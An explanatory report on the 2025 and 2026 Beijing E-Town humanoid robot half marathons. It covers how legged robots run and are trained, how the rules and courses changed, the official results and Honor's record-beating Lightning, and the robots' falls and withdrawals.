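# Humanoid robot running from the 2025 to the 2026 Beijing half marathon

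## The two races, their rules, and how a humanoid robot runs

The Beijing E-Town humanoid robot half marathon is an annual 21.0975 km road race for two-legged robots. Beijing E-Town, a government development zone in the south-east of the city, organises it together with a half marathon for people. The robots have raced twice, on 19 April 2025 and 19 April 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026) dates the third race to 18 April 2027. About 12,000 people took part each year, following the same route as the robots at the same time of day, with barriers or strips of greenery between the two lanes.

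Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center (X-Humanoid), won the first race in 2:40:42. A year later Lightning, a 169 cm robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won in 50:26, which is faster than the human world record of 57:20, as Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) pointed out. Tiangong Ultra averaged 2.2 metres a second and Lightning 7.0. The organisers also rewrote much of the rulebook and moved the course between the two races, so some of the differences in the results are not due to the robots.

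### Running on two legs

A person or robot is running rather than walking if both feet are in the air for a fraction of a second between one foot's push-off and the other's landing. This interval is called the flight phase. The 2025 rules allowed both gaits, and a robot could finish within the time limit at a brisk walk.

Flight makes running hard on the legs. Gravity pulls on the robot all the time, but a leg can push back only while its foot is down. The push and the pull must balance over a full step, so the average upward force during contact equals the robot's weight times the ratio of step time to contact time. A robot whose foot is down for half of each step must push with twice its weight on average, and more at the peak.

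Speed is step length times step frequency. At three steps a second, for example, Tiangong Ultra's 2025 average speed requires steps of 0.73 m, and Lightning's 2026 average requires steps of 2.3 m. At four steps a second, Lightning would still need steps of 1.7 m, about its own height. A robot can take steps that long because it covers much of the distance in the air, which again requires a harder push from each leg.

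The push comes from the joint actuators, each of which moves one joint and consists of an electric motor, a gearbox, sensors that measure the joint's angle and speed, and electronics that power the motor. An actuator produces torque, a turning force measured in newton metres (N·m). Torque equals the force multiplied by the distance from the joint to the line along which the force acts. A 55 kg robot, roughly the size of Tiangong Ultra, weighs about 540 newtons. If one leg pushes with twice that force along a line 10 cm from the knee, the knee actuator has to supply about 108 N·m at every stride.

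To run faster, a robot needs both more torque and quicker joints, but a gearbox can only trade one for the other. Gearing that multiplies a motor's torque by ten divides its turning speed by ten. Heat also limits the robot's speed. The heat produced in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque, so a leg that pushes 40 per cent harder heats its motors about twice as fast. This hardly matters over a hundred metres, but over 21 km the motors have time to get hot, and the robot must shed the heat or slow down.

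The number of actuators varies widely between robots. Li (2026) describes an entry from the start-up Zhishen Technology with only 12. More joints give a robot a more human range of movement but also more parts that can fail. The ankle is the weakest joint because the foot strikes the road throughout the race, according to Huanqiu's *人形机器人挑战“半马” 冠军靠什么赢得比赛?* (2025), a reprint of a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. Many developers put running shoes or fresh insoles on their robots because of these impacts.

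### Balance and steering

In both categories of the race, the robot's own software moves its legs. A person with a remote control only steers.

A humanoid robot's control system can be divided into two layers. The lower layer, the balance controller, reads the joint angles and the body's tilt and rotation, then computes what every joint should do next, typically fifty times a second or more. The upper layer supplies the target forward speed and turning rate. A person sets these under remote control, while in autonomous navigation a second program sets them by comparing the robot's position with a planned path. Chinese engineers call the upper layer the "brain" and the lower one the "cerebellum", after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement.

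A robot may be slow to reach the speed it is commanded to run. In The Beijing News' *解码机器人赛跑* (2026), Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at X-Humanoid, explained this for the sprints at a later event, the World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026. The robot needs time to get up to speed after the start command, so the team trains the motion-control network to accelerate harder and follow the commanded speed more closely. Autonomous and remote-controlled robots can use the same balance controller, so a robot's race category doesn't show how well it stays upright.

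Engineers now commonly train the balance controller by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error usually done in simulation. They decide what earns reward. For running, the controller typically gains points at each instant for matching the commanded speed and staying upright, and loses points for jerky movement, wasted energy and falls. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the controller towards the movements that scored better.

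The trained controller is called the policy. It is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second, and it normally does not change on race day. According to *加速奔跑的,不只是机器人* (Wang, 2026), X-Humanoid trained Tiangong with more than ten thousand virtual robots, which ran for a combined 27,300 hours, or about three years. Each robot ran for less than three hours on average. Engineers do not have to design the gait in advance. Han said that Tiangong Omni, a small X-Humanoid sprinter, learned in simulation to take bends in a low, dinosaur-like crouch.

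The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real physics that can make a trained policy fail on hardware. For example, the simulated motor may respond a few milliseconds too soon, or the simulated road may lack a loose manhole cover. A common remedy is to randomly vary friction, body weight and motor strength during training, so that the policy works across a range of conditions. According to Li, Zhishen's engineers also record real places with sensors, rebuild them in a simulator, train the policy there and then transfer it to the robot. A half marathon is a difficult test for these methods because the robot changes during the race. The motors heat up, the battery voltage drops and the soles wear down, so a policy that ran well at the first kilometre has to control a robot that responds differently by the twentieth.

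### The rules of 2025 and 2026

For the first race, the organisers mainly wanted robots to finish. The registration notice, Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town!* (2025), admitted any robot that looked humanoid and moved on two legs without wheels, and said the generous time limit was meant to help more robots complete the course. Two days before the start, Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025) advised teams to run the whole race with one robot and one battery, but allowed them to replace either. Aid stations along the route stocked batteries and tools, and support vehicles patrolled to make repairs.

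By December 2025 the aim had shifted towards autonomy. *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon* (Yang, 2025) quotes Liang Liang, deputy director of the committee that administers E-Town, as saying at a briefing, "Autonomy is no longer optional." Liang wanted to discourage quick fixes on the road and make teams build sturdier robots. At the same briefing, the organisers ended the use of followers on foot and told remote operators to stay in their vehicles unless they had to get out, according to *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑* (Sun, 2025). The remaining 2026 rules appear in two race-day accounts, the People's Daily report *“跑得真快!”50分26秒,“闪电”夺冠!* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and the official *Who is Winner?* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026).

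| Rule | 2025 | 2026 | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Autonomous, following along, or remote control, all on equal terms | Autonomous navigation or remote control, in one ranking | Beijing Municipal Government; Hu and colleagues |
| Coefficient | None | 1.0 for autonomous navigation, 1.2 for remote control | Hu and colleagues |
| Staff on the course | No number in the registration notice; engineers ran beside the robots | No followers on foot; remote operators stay in vehicles unless necessary | Beijing Municipal Government; Sun |
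| Touching the robot | Battery changes, repairs and replacement | For autonomous robots, four permitted situations | Beijing Municipal Government; Li |
| Battery changes | Clock keeps running, no added penalty | Up to three; sources differ on penalties | Huanqiu; Yang |
| Replacement robot | 10 minutes each time | 15 minutes for the first, 20 for the second | Beijing Municipal Government for 2025 |
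| Time limit for robots | 4 h 10 min, after earlier notices of 3 h 30 min | 3 h 40 min | Huanqiu; Xinhua |
| Height | No limit in the registration notice; the field ranged from 75 to 180 cm | 75 to 180 cm | Huanqiu; Hu and colleagues |
| Start | Same time as the people; no interval between robots in the registration notice | One robot every 30 seconds | Beijing Municipal Government; Beijing Municipal Government |

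Several of these entries need a defence, because published accounts contradict one another.

The first is whether a battery change carried a time penalty in 2025. CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025), published two days before the race, described a penalty for changes made away from a supply station. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025), published two days after it, gave a ten-minute penalty for both battery changes and replacement robots. The CCTV report says that under the final rule, a battery change anywhere on the course carried no penalty beyond the time it took. The winner's figures support CCTV. Tiangong Ultra changed batteries three times and was never replaced. The race began at 7:30, and the robot finished at 10:11, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half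 Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Those 2 hours 41 minutes match the official time of 2:40:42, which leaves no room for a penalty of even one minute.

Published accounts give the 2025 time limit as 3 h 10 min, 3 h 30 min or 4 h 10 min. The 3 h 10 min limit applied to the human runners, as Briefly's *Humans Still Tops* makes clear, so it can't support the claim that only one robot finished in time. The 3 h 30 min limit comes from the March registration notice, and CGTN repeated it as the condition for a medal. CCTV reported 4 h 10 min on the day of the race, and that limit was probably the one in force. Du (2025), in *World's first humanoid robot half-marathon held in Beijing*, gives the second-placed team, from the company Noetix Robotics, a time of 3:27:50 with one change of robot. Other accounts give about 3 h 37 min, which fits the same run with ten minutes added. Under a strict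 limit of 3 h 30 min on the total, the team would have lost its place.

Accounts of the 2026 race disagree on the interval between starts. Some say the robots left one minute apart from a Z-shaped formation, but the municipal government and People's Daily both say 30 seconds, and the official race-day account deserves more weight on a point of procedure. With more than a hundred teams, the last robot would start at least 50 minutes after the first even at the shorter interval. Xinhua gives the time limit as 3 h 40 min but does not say when the clock began for each robot, which could matter a great deal for a late starter.

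The 2026 rules on battery changes are unclear, and no official text settles the question. Liang promised stricter penalties for changes on the track, but later descriptions of the rules allow three changes, with a penalty only if the team leaves the course to make them. The organisers may have softened the plan between December and April, or the two descriptions may use "on the track" differently.

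Staff could handle an autonomous robot in four situations, but here too little is known beyond the number. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) mentions staff who followed in vehicles and helped when a battery ran low or overheated, so the four presumably include these battery problems. "Autonomous" in this race therefore meant that the robot steered itself, though staff could still touch it between start and finish.

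### From running time to ranking

In 2025 the organisers calculated each team's result by adding its penalties to its time on the course, regardless of how the robot steered. CGTN quoted an official as saying that they subtracted the penalties, but this must be a slip, because it would have rewarded teams for breaking the rules.

The 2026 formula has one more term:

ranking time = (net time × coefficient) + penalties

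A robot's net time ran from its own start to its finish, so starting late did not add to it. Chips on the robots and pressure-sensitive mats recorded the time automatically at the start, checkpoints, aid stations and finish. A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and noted violations, battery changes and penalties as they happened.

In the municipal government's example, a remote-controlled robot with a net time of 60 minutes is ranked at 72. Penalties are added after the multiplication, so one replacement robot adds 15 minutes in both categories. The remote-controlled team would then be ranked at 87 minutes, and an autonomous team with the same net time at 75. Liang told Xinhua that the coefficient was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation, which robots will need for everyday uses.

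The coefficient gave teams a strong incentive to run autonomously. If neither robot had a penalty, a remote-controlled one had to finish in less than five-sixths of an autonomous robot's time to beat it. Against Lightning's winning 50:26, that meant just over 42 minutes. Steering by hand was therefore a large disadvantage for a team whose robot could find its own way. For a team whose navigation was likely to fail, remote control could still be the better choice, since a wrong turn or a collision could lose far more time than the coefficient added.

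### The two courses

The 2025 race started at the southern edge of Nanhaizi Park and finished at an industrial park beside Tongming Lake. The 2026 race went roughly the other way, from Kechuang 17th Street next to the lake to a finish inside Nanhaizi Park. According to Sun, the new route ran along main city roads, over a stretch used for international motor races, and through the park.

The 2025 course had the steeper reported maximum slope. CGTN's *World's first humanoid half-marathon held in Beijing* (2025) and TechNode both give 9 degrees, or nearly 16 per cent. For 2026, China Today reports at most 8 per cent uphill (about 4.6 degrees) and 6 per cent downhill, with 100 metres of climbing in total. A 16 per cent slope would be unusual on a city street, so the 2025 figure may be a percentage misreported as degrees. In that case the steepest climbs of the two years were nearly the same.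 But CCTV mentions short steep slopes in 2025, so 9 degrees could also be right for a brief ramp.

The demand on a robot's motors during a climb depends on its speed as well as the gradient. At their average paces, Tiangong Ultra would have risen 0.34 metres a second on a 9-degree slope, and Lightning 0.56 metres a second on an 8 per cent slope. Either robot may have slowed down on the hills.

Speed matters even more in the bends, because the sideways force a runner needs there grows with the square of speed. A robot taking the same corner at Lightning's average pace would need about ten times as much force, for its weight, as one at Tiangong Ultra's. The 2025 course had six left turns and eight right turns, all of at least 90 degrees, according to CCTV. The 2026 course had turns of nearly 90 degrees, but the race reports don't include how many.

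The surfaces are harder to rank by roughness. In 2025 the robots crossed smooth asphalt, cracked and potholed road, stone slabs, grass and gravel. The organisers of the 2026 race advertised more than ten types of terrain, but their examples (flat road, slopes, curves, narrow sections) describe the road's shape more than its material. Li adds manhole covers and alternating hard and soft ground. These descriptions don't show that the 2026 surface was rougher, and the grass and gravel of 2025 may well have been worse for a robot's ankles.

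Teams in 2026 also had more help learning the route. The organisers offered each team a personal assistant whose services included mapping the course (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). On the night of 11 April, more than 70 teams ran the full distance under race rules (Beijing Municipal Government, *Race to Start This Weekend!*, 2026). The 2025 teams had a qualifying race and night training, but the 2026 rehearsal was the first at night over the whole 21.0975 km. It took place a week before the race, so a team whose robot overheated at kilometre 15, for example, would have had time to work on the problem.

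### Teams, robots and starters

Some reports of the 2026 race give its size as more than 100 and others as more than 300, because the registration figures count both teams and robots. When entries closed on 10 March, over 100 teams had applied with more than 300 robots of 26 brands, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). A team can register spare robots in case the first one fails, which would explain the average of about three per team. The 300 robots did not all line up to race, since starting them one every 30 seconds would have taken two and a half hours.

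A completion rate should therefore count teams. Even then, the 2026 total is uncertain, because the official race-day account says only that "over 100 teams" competed and doesn't separate those that registered from those that started. The 2025 total is less uncertain. *Beijing to Host World's First Half Marathon for Androids* (Qiao, 2025) reported that organisers announced 21 teams the day before the race, while official accounts on the day gave 20. Six teams finished, so the completion rate was 29 or 30 per cent.

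Not every team developed its own robot. The 2026 rules allowed one organisation to enter up to three teams with the same model. Xinhua's race photographs show at least five teams with Lightnings and five with the H1, a robot from the Hangzhou company Unitree Robotics, so either several organisations entered the same model or the organisers applied the cap less strictly. All five foreign teams ran robots made in China. A team can also be independent of the robot's maker. After a Unitree G1 fell at the start in 2025, Unitree told TechNode that outside teams had operated the robot and that the company had not entered the race.

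The 2026 race therefore tested fewer robot designs than teams. If one model runs well, several teams using it finish, and a fault in its software can cause several to fail.

### Which changes get in the way of a comparison

The winners' times are the least affected. Lightning's coefficient was 1.0, so its net time did not change, and Tiangong Ultra's 2:40:42 includes no penalty. Both races covered the same distance and kept the clock running during battery changes. The different roads and the extra rehearsal may have changed the times by some minutes, but they are very unlikely to account for the full 110 minutes between the two winners.

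Completion rates are a much less reliable basis for comparing the two years. The shorter time limit and the ban on followers on foot made finishing harder in 2026, while the rehearsal and the chance to run a proven model made it easier. A robot that needed 3 hours 50 minutes would have counted as a finisher under the 2025 limit reported by CCTV but not under the 2026 limit. Replacement robots complicate the figures for both years, because a team that used one could still receive credit for the full course. The higher penalty in 2026 affected such a team's rank but not its status as a finisher. Nobody has published the data needed to separate these effects.

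There is no proper baseline for measuring progress in autonomy. The organisers counted 38 per cent of registered teams as autonomous in 2026. In 2025 they had no such category, and they let robots that followed along compete on the same terms as remote-controlled robots. China Today writes that most robots in the first race needed an operator's guidance all the way, which is plausible but is not a count. The coefficient also gave teams a new reason to switch to autonomy, so some of the 38 per cent may have had the ability earlier but no reason to use it.

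Rankings are the least comparable results between the two races. The first robot across the line in 2026 was another Lightning, which the Jueying Chitu team steered by remote control to a net time of 48:19, which the coefficient raised to 57:59. Under the 2025 rules, and assuming no penalties, the robot would have won.

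## The official results and which teams improved

Four robots of Honor's Lightning model ran the 2026 half marathon in under 54 minutes. Three of them steered themselves and took the top three places. The fourth, remotely controlled by the Jueying Chitu team, was faster than all three but ranked behind them after the coefficient was applied to its time.

The table lists these four with two slower runs by makers that had also raced in 2025. Sun gives the times for second and third place, which Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) rounds to 51 and 53 minutes. The time for X-Humanoid's Tiangong Ultra comes from 李, 陶 and 陈 (2026), who covered the race for the Global Times. The time in the last row, for the Shanghai start-up Banxing Technology, is an estimate based on clock times in 新民晚报 (2026), a Shanghai evening newspaper. The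 ranked times assume no penalties, since none of these sources lists any.

| 2026 place | Team | Robot | Maker | Steering | Net time | Ranked time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monkey King (Qitiandasheng) | Lightning | Honor | Autonomous | 50:26 | 50:26 |
| 2 | Leitingshandian | Lightning | Honor | Autonomous | 50:56 | 50:56 |
| 3 | Xinghuoliaoyuan | Lightning | Honor | Autonomous | 53:01 | 53:01 |
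| Below 3 | Jueying Chitu | Lightning | Honor | Remote control | 48:19 | 57:59 |
| Below 3 | X-Humanoid's team | Tiangong Ultra | X-Humanoid | Autonomous | about 1:15 | about 1:15 |
| Below 3 | Boarding Pass (Dengjipai) | Banxing's own model | Banxing | Remote control | about 2:47 | about 3:20 |

The organisers counted 102 teams and 47 finishers, of which 18 ran autonomously and 29 under remote control.

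The Jueying Chitu team's remote-controlled robot finished in 48:19, faster than the winner's 50:26, but the organisers multiplied its time by 1.2, which put it almost five minutes behind third place. It would have won with any coefficient below 1.044 (50:26 divided by 48:19), come second with one of up to 1.054, and come third with one of up to 1.097.

The two robots' net times differ by 2 minutes 7 seconds, but this is a poor measure of how much autonomous steering slows a robot, because the gap could easily have other causes. Hu and colleagues note that the remote-controlled robot started first, so it had nobody to overtake. The three autonomous Lightnings also finished up to 2 minutes 35 seconds apart, although they were the same model.

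### Third place and the number of finishers in 2025

The official top three in 2025 were X-Humanoid's Tiangong team, Noetix Robotics' Little Rascal team and the Xingzhe No. 2 team from the Shanghai company DroidUp, according to Huanqiu. A second Noetix robot had crossed the line third, ahead of DroidUp's. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that the second Noetix team had used three substitute robots, and that a penalty of more than an hour dropped it to fourth, behind DroidUp.

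| 2025 place | Team | Robot | Maker | Steering | Net time | Ranked time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tiangong | Tiangong Ultra | X-Humanoid | Followed a human guide with a radio beacon | 2:40:42 | 2:40:42 |
| 2 | Little Rascal | N2 | Noetix | Remote control | 3:27:50 | about 3:37 |
| 3 | Xingzhe No. 2 | X02, or Walker No. 2 | DroidUp | Probably remote control | Unclear | about 4:50 |
| 4 | Second Noetix team | N2 | Noetix | Probably remote control | Under 4:50 | Over 4:50 |
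| 4 or 5 | Banxing | Banxing's own model | Banxing | Probably remote control | Unclear | 5:27:19 |

Asia Times gives DroidUp's time as 4:50 and Little Rascal's as 3:37. The 3:37 includes the penalty, so the 4:50 is probably a ranked time too. The bounds for the second Noetix team are based on the 4:50, because that team's robot crossed the finish line before DroidUp's but ranked behind it.

Noetix received a one-hour penalty for three robot replacements, although the published rule of ten minutes per replacement should have added only 30 minutes. The team complained that the organisers had changed the rule to its disadvantage and said it would protest. A penalty that rose with each replacement would explain both the hour added to Noetix's time and the ten minutes added to that of Little Rascal, which replaced its robot once.

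Accounts of DroidUp's own run also conflict, though it keeps third place whichever is right. Modern Express' *它们的每一步，都是科技的一大步* (2025) says it changed neither battery nor robot during the race, while Du reports that the third-placed Shanghai team changed robots twice. DroidUp's founder, Li Qingdu, claimed only the fewest battery changes in the field, as quoted by Qiao (2025) in *World’s First Android Half Marathon in Beijing Sparks Investor Interest*. Du's page dates from 12:20 on race day, exactly when a robot that left at 7:30 and ran for 4 hours 50 minutes would have finished, so Du may have been describing provisional standings. But if the 4:50 includes two ten-minute penalties, the robot finished at noon and Du could be right.

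Bloomberg puts the second Noetix team in fourth place, but 新民晚报 puts Banxing there. Both could be right if Banxing was the fourth-placed company rather than the fourth-placed team.

The two counts of entrants, 20 and 21, probably differ because one listed team did not start. However, Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH-backed robot triumphs in historic half-marathon* (2025) says Tiangong Ultra beat 20 others.

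The number of finishers depends on the time allowed:

- Within 3 h 10 min, the limit for the human runners, only Tiangong Ultra finished, as iRunFar's *Results of the Human vs Robot Half Marathon* (2025) points out.
- Within four hours, Bloomberg counts four. The known times allow three at most, because DroidUp needed 4:50.
- With no limit, six robots covered the course. Qiao reports that all six received an award from the organisers.

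The usual count of six finishers therefore includes robots that finished long after the 4 h 10 min limit reported on race day. Only two or three of the six would have met the 2026 limit of 3 h 40 min.

### How much X-Humanoid improved

The winner's average speed rose from 2.19 metres a second in 2025 to 6.97 in 2026, a factor of 3.19. A different company won each year, so the increase reflects both the progress of returning teams and the arrival of a new one.

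X-Humanoid offers the best evidence about returning teams because it entered a robot of the same name in both years. Its time fell from 2:40:42 in 2025 to about 1:15:00 in 2026. Its average speed therefore rose from 2.19 to about 4.69 metres a second, a factor of 2.14. Lightning was 1.49 times as fast as X-Humanoid's 2026 entry, and so 3.19 times as fast as its 2025 entry.

These factors multiply, so their logarithms add and can be used to divide the total gain into shares. The logarithm of 2.14 is 0.76 and that of 3.19 is 1.16, so X-Humanoid's own improvement makes up about two thirds of the gain. Measured in minutes, its share is 78 per cent, or 86 of the 110 minutes saved. The logarithm is the fairer measure because minutes are easier to save from a slow time. Saving ten minutes requires running about 7 per cent faster from a time of 2:40, but 20 per cent faster from 1:00.

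At least two thirds of the improvement would have happened without Honor. If another maker's robot beat 1:15, which is quite possible among 47 finishers, Honor's arrival accounts for less than a third of it.

Nearly all of X-Humanoid's gain came from faster running. In 2025 Tiangong Ultra fell once and stopped for three battery changes, but it still averaged 7.88 km/h over the whole race, including stops. The team told Beijing Municipal Government that the robot had kept to seven or eight kilometres an hour. At a steady 8 km/h without stops, it would have finished in 2:38, less than three minutes sooner. Its top speed at the time was 12 km/h, and it would have finished in 1:45 if it could have held that speed. In 2026 the robot averaged nearly 17 km/h.

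In 2025, X-Humanoid's robot followed a person who ran ahead with a signalling device on his lower back. In 2026, it ran more than twice as fast and, according to 李 and colleagues, did so autonomously and without human intervention.

The robot kept its name but had some changes. Beihang University's *Beihang robot successfully completes 2026 Humanoid Robot Half Marathon* (2026) calls the platform "Tiangong ULTRA 2026", which suggests a revised model. The factor of 2.14 reflects a year of development by one organisation, and new parts may account for much of it.

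Beihang's own entry shows how quickly a new team could use that work. Its students, in a joint team with X-Humanoid, confirmed their place only in March 2026. They trained a controller in simulation from recordings of human running, fine-tuned it on the robot, and finished the race in April despite an overheating motor and an unstable gait. The university gives no finishing time, but the result suggests that by 2026 a group with the right robot and software could finish the course after weeks of preparation.

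### The other teams from 2025

Banxing is the only other returning team whose two races can be compared, though its figures are less precise. In 2025 it changed robots five times and finished in 5:27:19, according to China Youth Daily's *机器人闯进“半马”赛道* (2025). In 2026 its remote-controlled robot started a few minutes after 7:50 and finished at 10:40, for a net time of roughly 2 hours 47 minutes. On these figures, its average speed nearly doubled.

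The true improvement is probably smaller. If the 2025 time includes ten minutes for each change of robot, the net time was about 4:37 and the factor falls to 1.7. A steeper penalty, like the one the second Noetix team seems to have received, would reduce it further.

The robot's running speed is a better guide to its improvement. Banxing told 新民晚报 that its 2025 robot ran at 1.8 metres a second, while its 2026 robot started the race at 4 metres a second and slowed to 3.6 when its joints got hot. The 2026 robot was a new design, first prototyped in November 2025, and the team raced the version it sells to customers.

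At a steady 3.6 metres a second, the robot would have finished in 1:38, more than an hour faster than it did. The team changed batteries seven times, but the first change took less than 20 seconds, and seven changes at that rate would account for only two or three minutes of that gap. The robot must have stopped for much longer, or run much more slowly, somewhere on the course.

Banxing's net time was only about six minutes slower than the winning time in 2025 and would have taken second place by a wide margin that year. In 2026, the robot was nearly two hours behind the winner.

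Much less information is available on the rest of the 2025 podium. *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (Liu and Hu, 2026) lists Noetix among the 2026 participants but gives no time for it. Noetix did not reach the podium, so its ranked time was slower than 53:01, but it could still have improved enormously on its 2025 time of 3 hours 37 minutes. Its N2 robot had a top speed of 3.5 metres a second in 2025 and averaged less than half of that in the race. A robot that held that top speed throughout would have finished in 1 hour 40 minutes.

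DroidUp does not appear in the 2026 race reports. A team called Xingzhe Taishan does, and its name is easy to confuse with DroidUp's Xingzhe No. 2. 李 and colleagues describe it as a team from Shandong that had run its robot a full half marathon on real roads every day since early March. They do not connect it with DroidUp or give the team's result.

Unitree, which had not entered in 2025, is harder to classify. Liu and Hu name the company as a participant in 2026. Sun reports that a Unitree H1 autonomously completed a winding 1.9 km qualifying course in 4:13. That is about 7.5 metres a second, faster than Lightning's average in the race. At that pace it would cover 1,500 metres in 3:20, six seconds faster than the human record of 3:26.

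The qualifying run shows that Honor was not the only maker with a robot this fast. At its qualifying pace, the H1 would have covered 21 km in 46:49, and an autonomous robot with that time and no penalties would have won. But no H1 reached the podium, most likely because a robot can withstand the heating and battery drain of that pace for four minutes but not for fifty.

### Honor's first race

Honor had no robot in the 2025 race. *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026) quotes Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer and coach of the winning robot, as saying that the company moved from mobile phones to humanoid robots "in just one year", which would mean it began building humanoids at about the time of the first race. At the company's press conference, a representative similarly said that the work had focused on adapting technology from consumer electronics (iRunFar, *2026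 Beijing E-Town Half Marathon*, 2026).

An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) also describes the team as a year old and credits it with 40,000 tests over 3,000 km. These figures need some caution because of their source. If they are right, Honor's robots covered the equivalent of 142 half marathons before the race but averaged only 75 metres per test, so most tests must have been short, perhaps with a few long runs among them.

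Xinhua also photographed a fifth Lightning, not listed in the table, crossing the finish line under remote control for the Pofengshandian team. Because these teams shared a design, Honor's sweep of the top three places is weaker evidence than if three independent designs had taken them.

Honor has no earlier result, so the races don't show how much it improved. Its first robots may have been slow in the summer of 2025 and improved very quickly, or they may have been fast from the start because the company had money and could buy from suppliers that already served the robot industry. According to the Caixin digest, Shang Yangxing attributed the win to hardware engineering and investment rather than any breakthrough, which is close to the second explanation. Shang is chief executive of BridgeDP Robotics, a Chinese firm that develops motion systems for robots.

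### The human record

Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon in March 2026, a month before the robots raced. Lightning's 50:26 is 6 minutes 54 seconds faster, which is a 14 per cent higher average speed. All four Lightnings in the table had faster net times than Kiplimo. The Jueying Chitu team's ranked time of 57:59 is slower than the record, but it is a competition score and is not comparable with a human time.

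The gap between robots and human runners closed quickly. In 2025 the fastest robot took more than two and a half times as long as the men's winner in Beijing, who ran 1:02:36. X-Humanoid's 2026 robot would still have finished about four minutes behind the 2025 women's winner, who ran 1:11:07.

Battery changes complicate the comparison with human runners. The clock keeps running during the changes, but they let a robot carry less weight. A human runner starts with nearly all the energy the race will require, while a robot that changes its battery three times has to carry only a quarter of its energy at once, and a lighter robot needs less torque at every step. It is not known how much slower Lightning would be with a battery big enough for the whole distance, but its time could increase by 14 per cent before Kiplimo would be faster.

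Help from people is a more serious qualification to the record. Semafor's *China’s robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) reports that the winning robot crashed, needed help from people, and was under remote control. The remote control claim is wrong, as the official result lists the winner as autonomous. Semafor may have confused the winner with the Jueying Chitu team's robot, in which case that robot could also be the one that crashed.

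The 50:26 finish shows that a two-legged robot with a support crew can complete a half marathon faster than any person has. If a robot cannot get up by itself, though, its time depends on having someone nearby, and it might not have finished the same course alone.

### What a single race day can establish

In April 2026, four Lightning robots averaged 7 metres a second for 50 minutes outdoors, or came close. One such run is enough to prove that a humanoid robot can do this, which was reasonable to doubt before then.

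A single run is much weaker evidence about which team is better. The four Lightnings' net times range from 48:19 to 53:01, a spread of about 10 per cent within one model. First and second place were 30 seconds apart, and their order could easily have been reversed on another day. The 49 per cent difference between Lightning and Tiangong Ultra is far too large for this variation to explain, unless X-Humanoid's robot had some trouble that its team did not mention. The doubling of X-Humanoid's speed since 2025 is also too large to explain this way.

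The published times also come mostly from the front of the field. Journalists reported the podium, the fastest run and the previous year's champion, along with a few teams that they or a university had a reason to follow. Without a full list of times, we can't tell whether the typical returning team doubled its speed, as X-Humanoid did, or improved much less.

A single race is even weaker evidence of reliability, because a robot that completes the course in only half its attempts could easily finish that one. Results from several robots of the same model are more informative. At least five Lightnings finished, but calculating their success rate would also require knowing how many started.

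## Falls, overheating and withdrawals on the course

More than half of the teams in the 2026 race did not finish. The organisers counted 47 finishers among 102 teams, 新民晚报 reported the next day. *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures. The completion rate rose from 29 per cent in 2025, when six of 21 teams finished, to 46 per cent in 2026. Because the field was nearly five times as large, the number of teams that did not finish still rose from 15 to 55.

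The 2025 field was so small that luck could explain the difference in finishing rates. If teams in both years had the same underlying chance of finishing, a gap this wide would still turn up about one time in seven. But the 2026 time limit of 3 h 40 min was stricter, and only two or three of the 2025 finishers would have met it. Under that limit the 2025 rate would have been 10 or 14 per cent, and luck is a poor explanation for a rise from there to 46 per cent. Much of that rise, however, comes from robots being faster rather than sturdier.

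Autonomous robots finished about as often as remote-controlled ones. They made up 18 of the 47 finishers, or 38 per cent, the same as their share of registered teams. 李 and colleagues put the autonomous share on race day at just over 40 per cent, which would mean that about 44 per cent of autonomous teams finished, compared with 47 per cent of remote-controlled ones. However, teams with unreliable navigation could choose remote control, so the same robot might well finish less often when it steers itself.

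### Why robots stopped in 2025

Reporters explained only a few of the 15 failures in 2025, and most of those happened near the start. The Unitree G1 that fell at the starting line never finished, according to 季春红 (2025) in *“钢铁跑手”如何挑战“体能极限”*, a report for the popular-science newspaper 科普时报. Unitree told TechNode that the outside team that operated the robot was to blame for "mishandling" it, and Bloomberg adds that the team had not used Unitree's algorithms. The Namibian's *Robots lose to humans in world's first half-marathon of its kind*, a reprint from Al Jazeera, describes a robot that collapsed moments after the starting gun, lay still for minutes and then got up. If this was the G1, it must have dropped out later.

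Huanhuan, a robot with a lifelike woman's head, also fell shortly after the start and withdrew. 季春红 attributes the fall to an unsteady gait and the withdrawal to the resulting damage. Tiangong Ultra fell once too, but it resumed running and won. Bloomberg mentions the fall without giving a cause.

A fall can break a robot even if it was standing still. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples from a standstill like a rigid pole, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres a second, as fast as Lightning ran. Huanhuan's fall scattered pieces of its body armour on the track. Another robot's head came off and rolled along the ground, though Bloomberg does not make clear whether a fall knocked it loose. Damage didn't always end a team's race. Engineers repaired a robot called Kuafu on the road after it fell.

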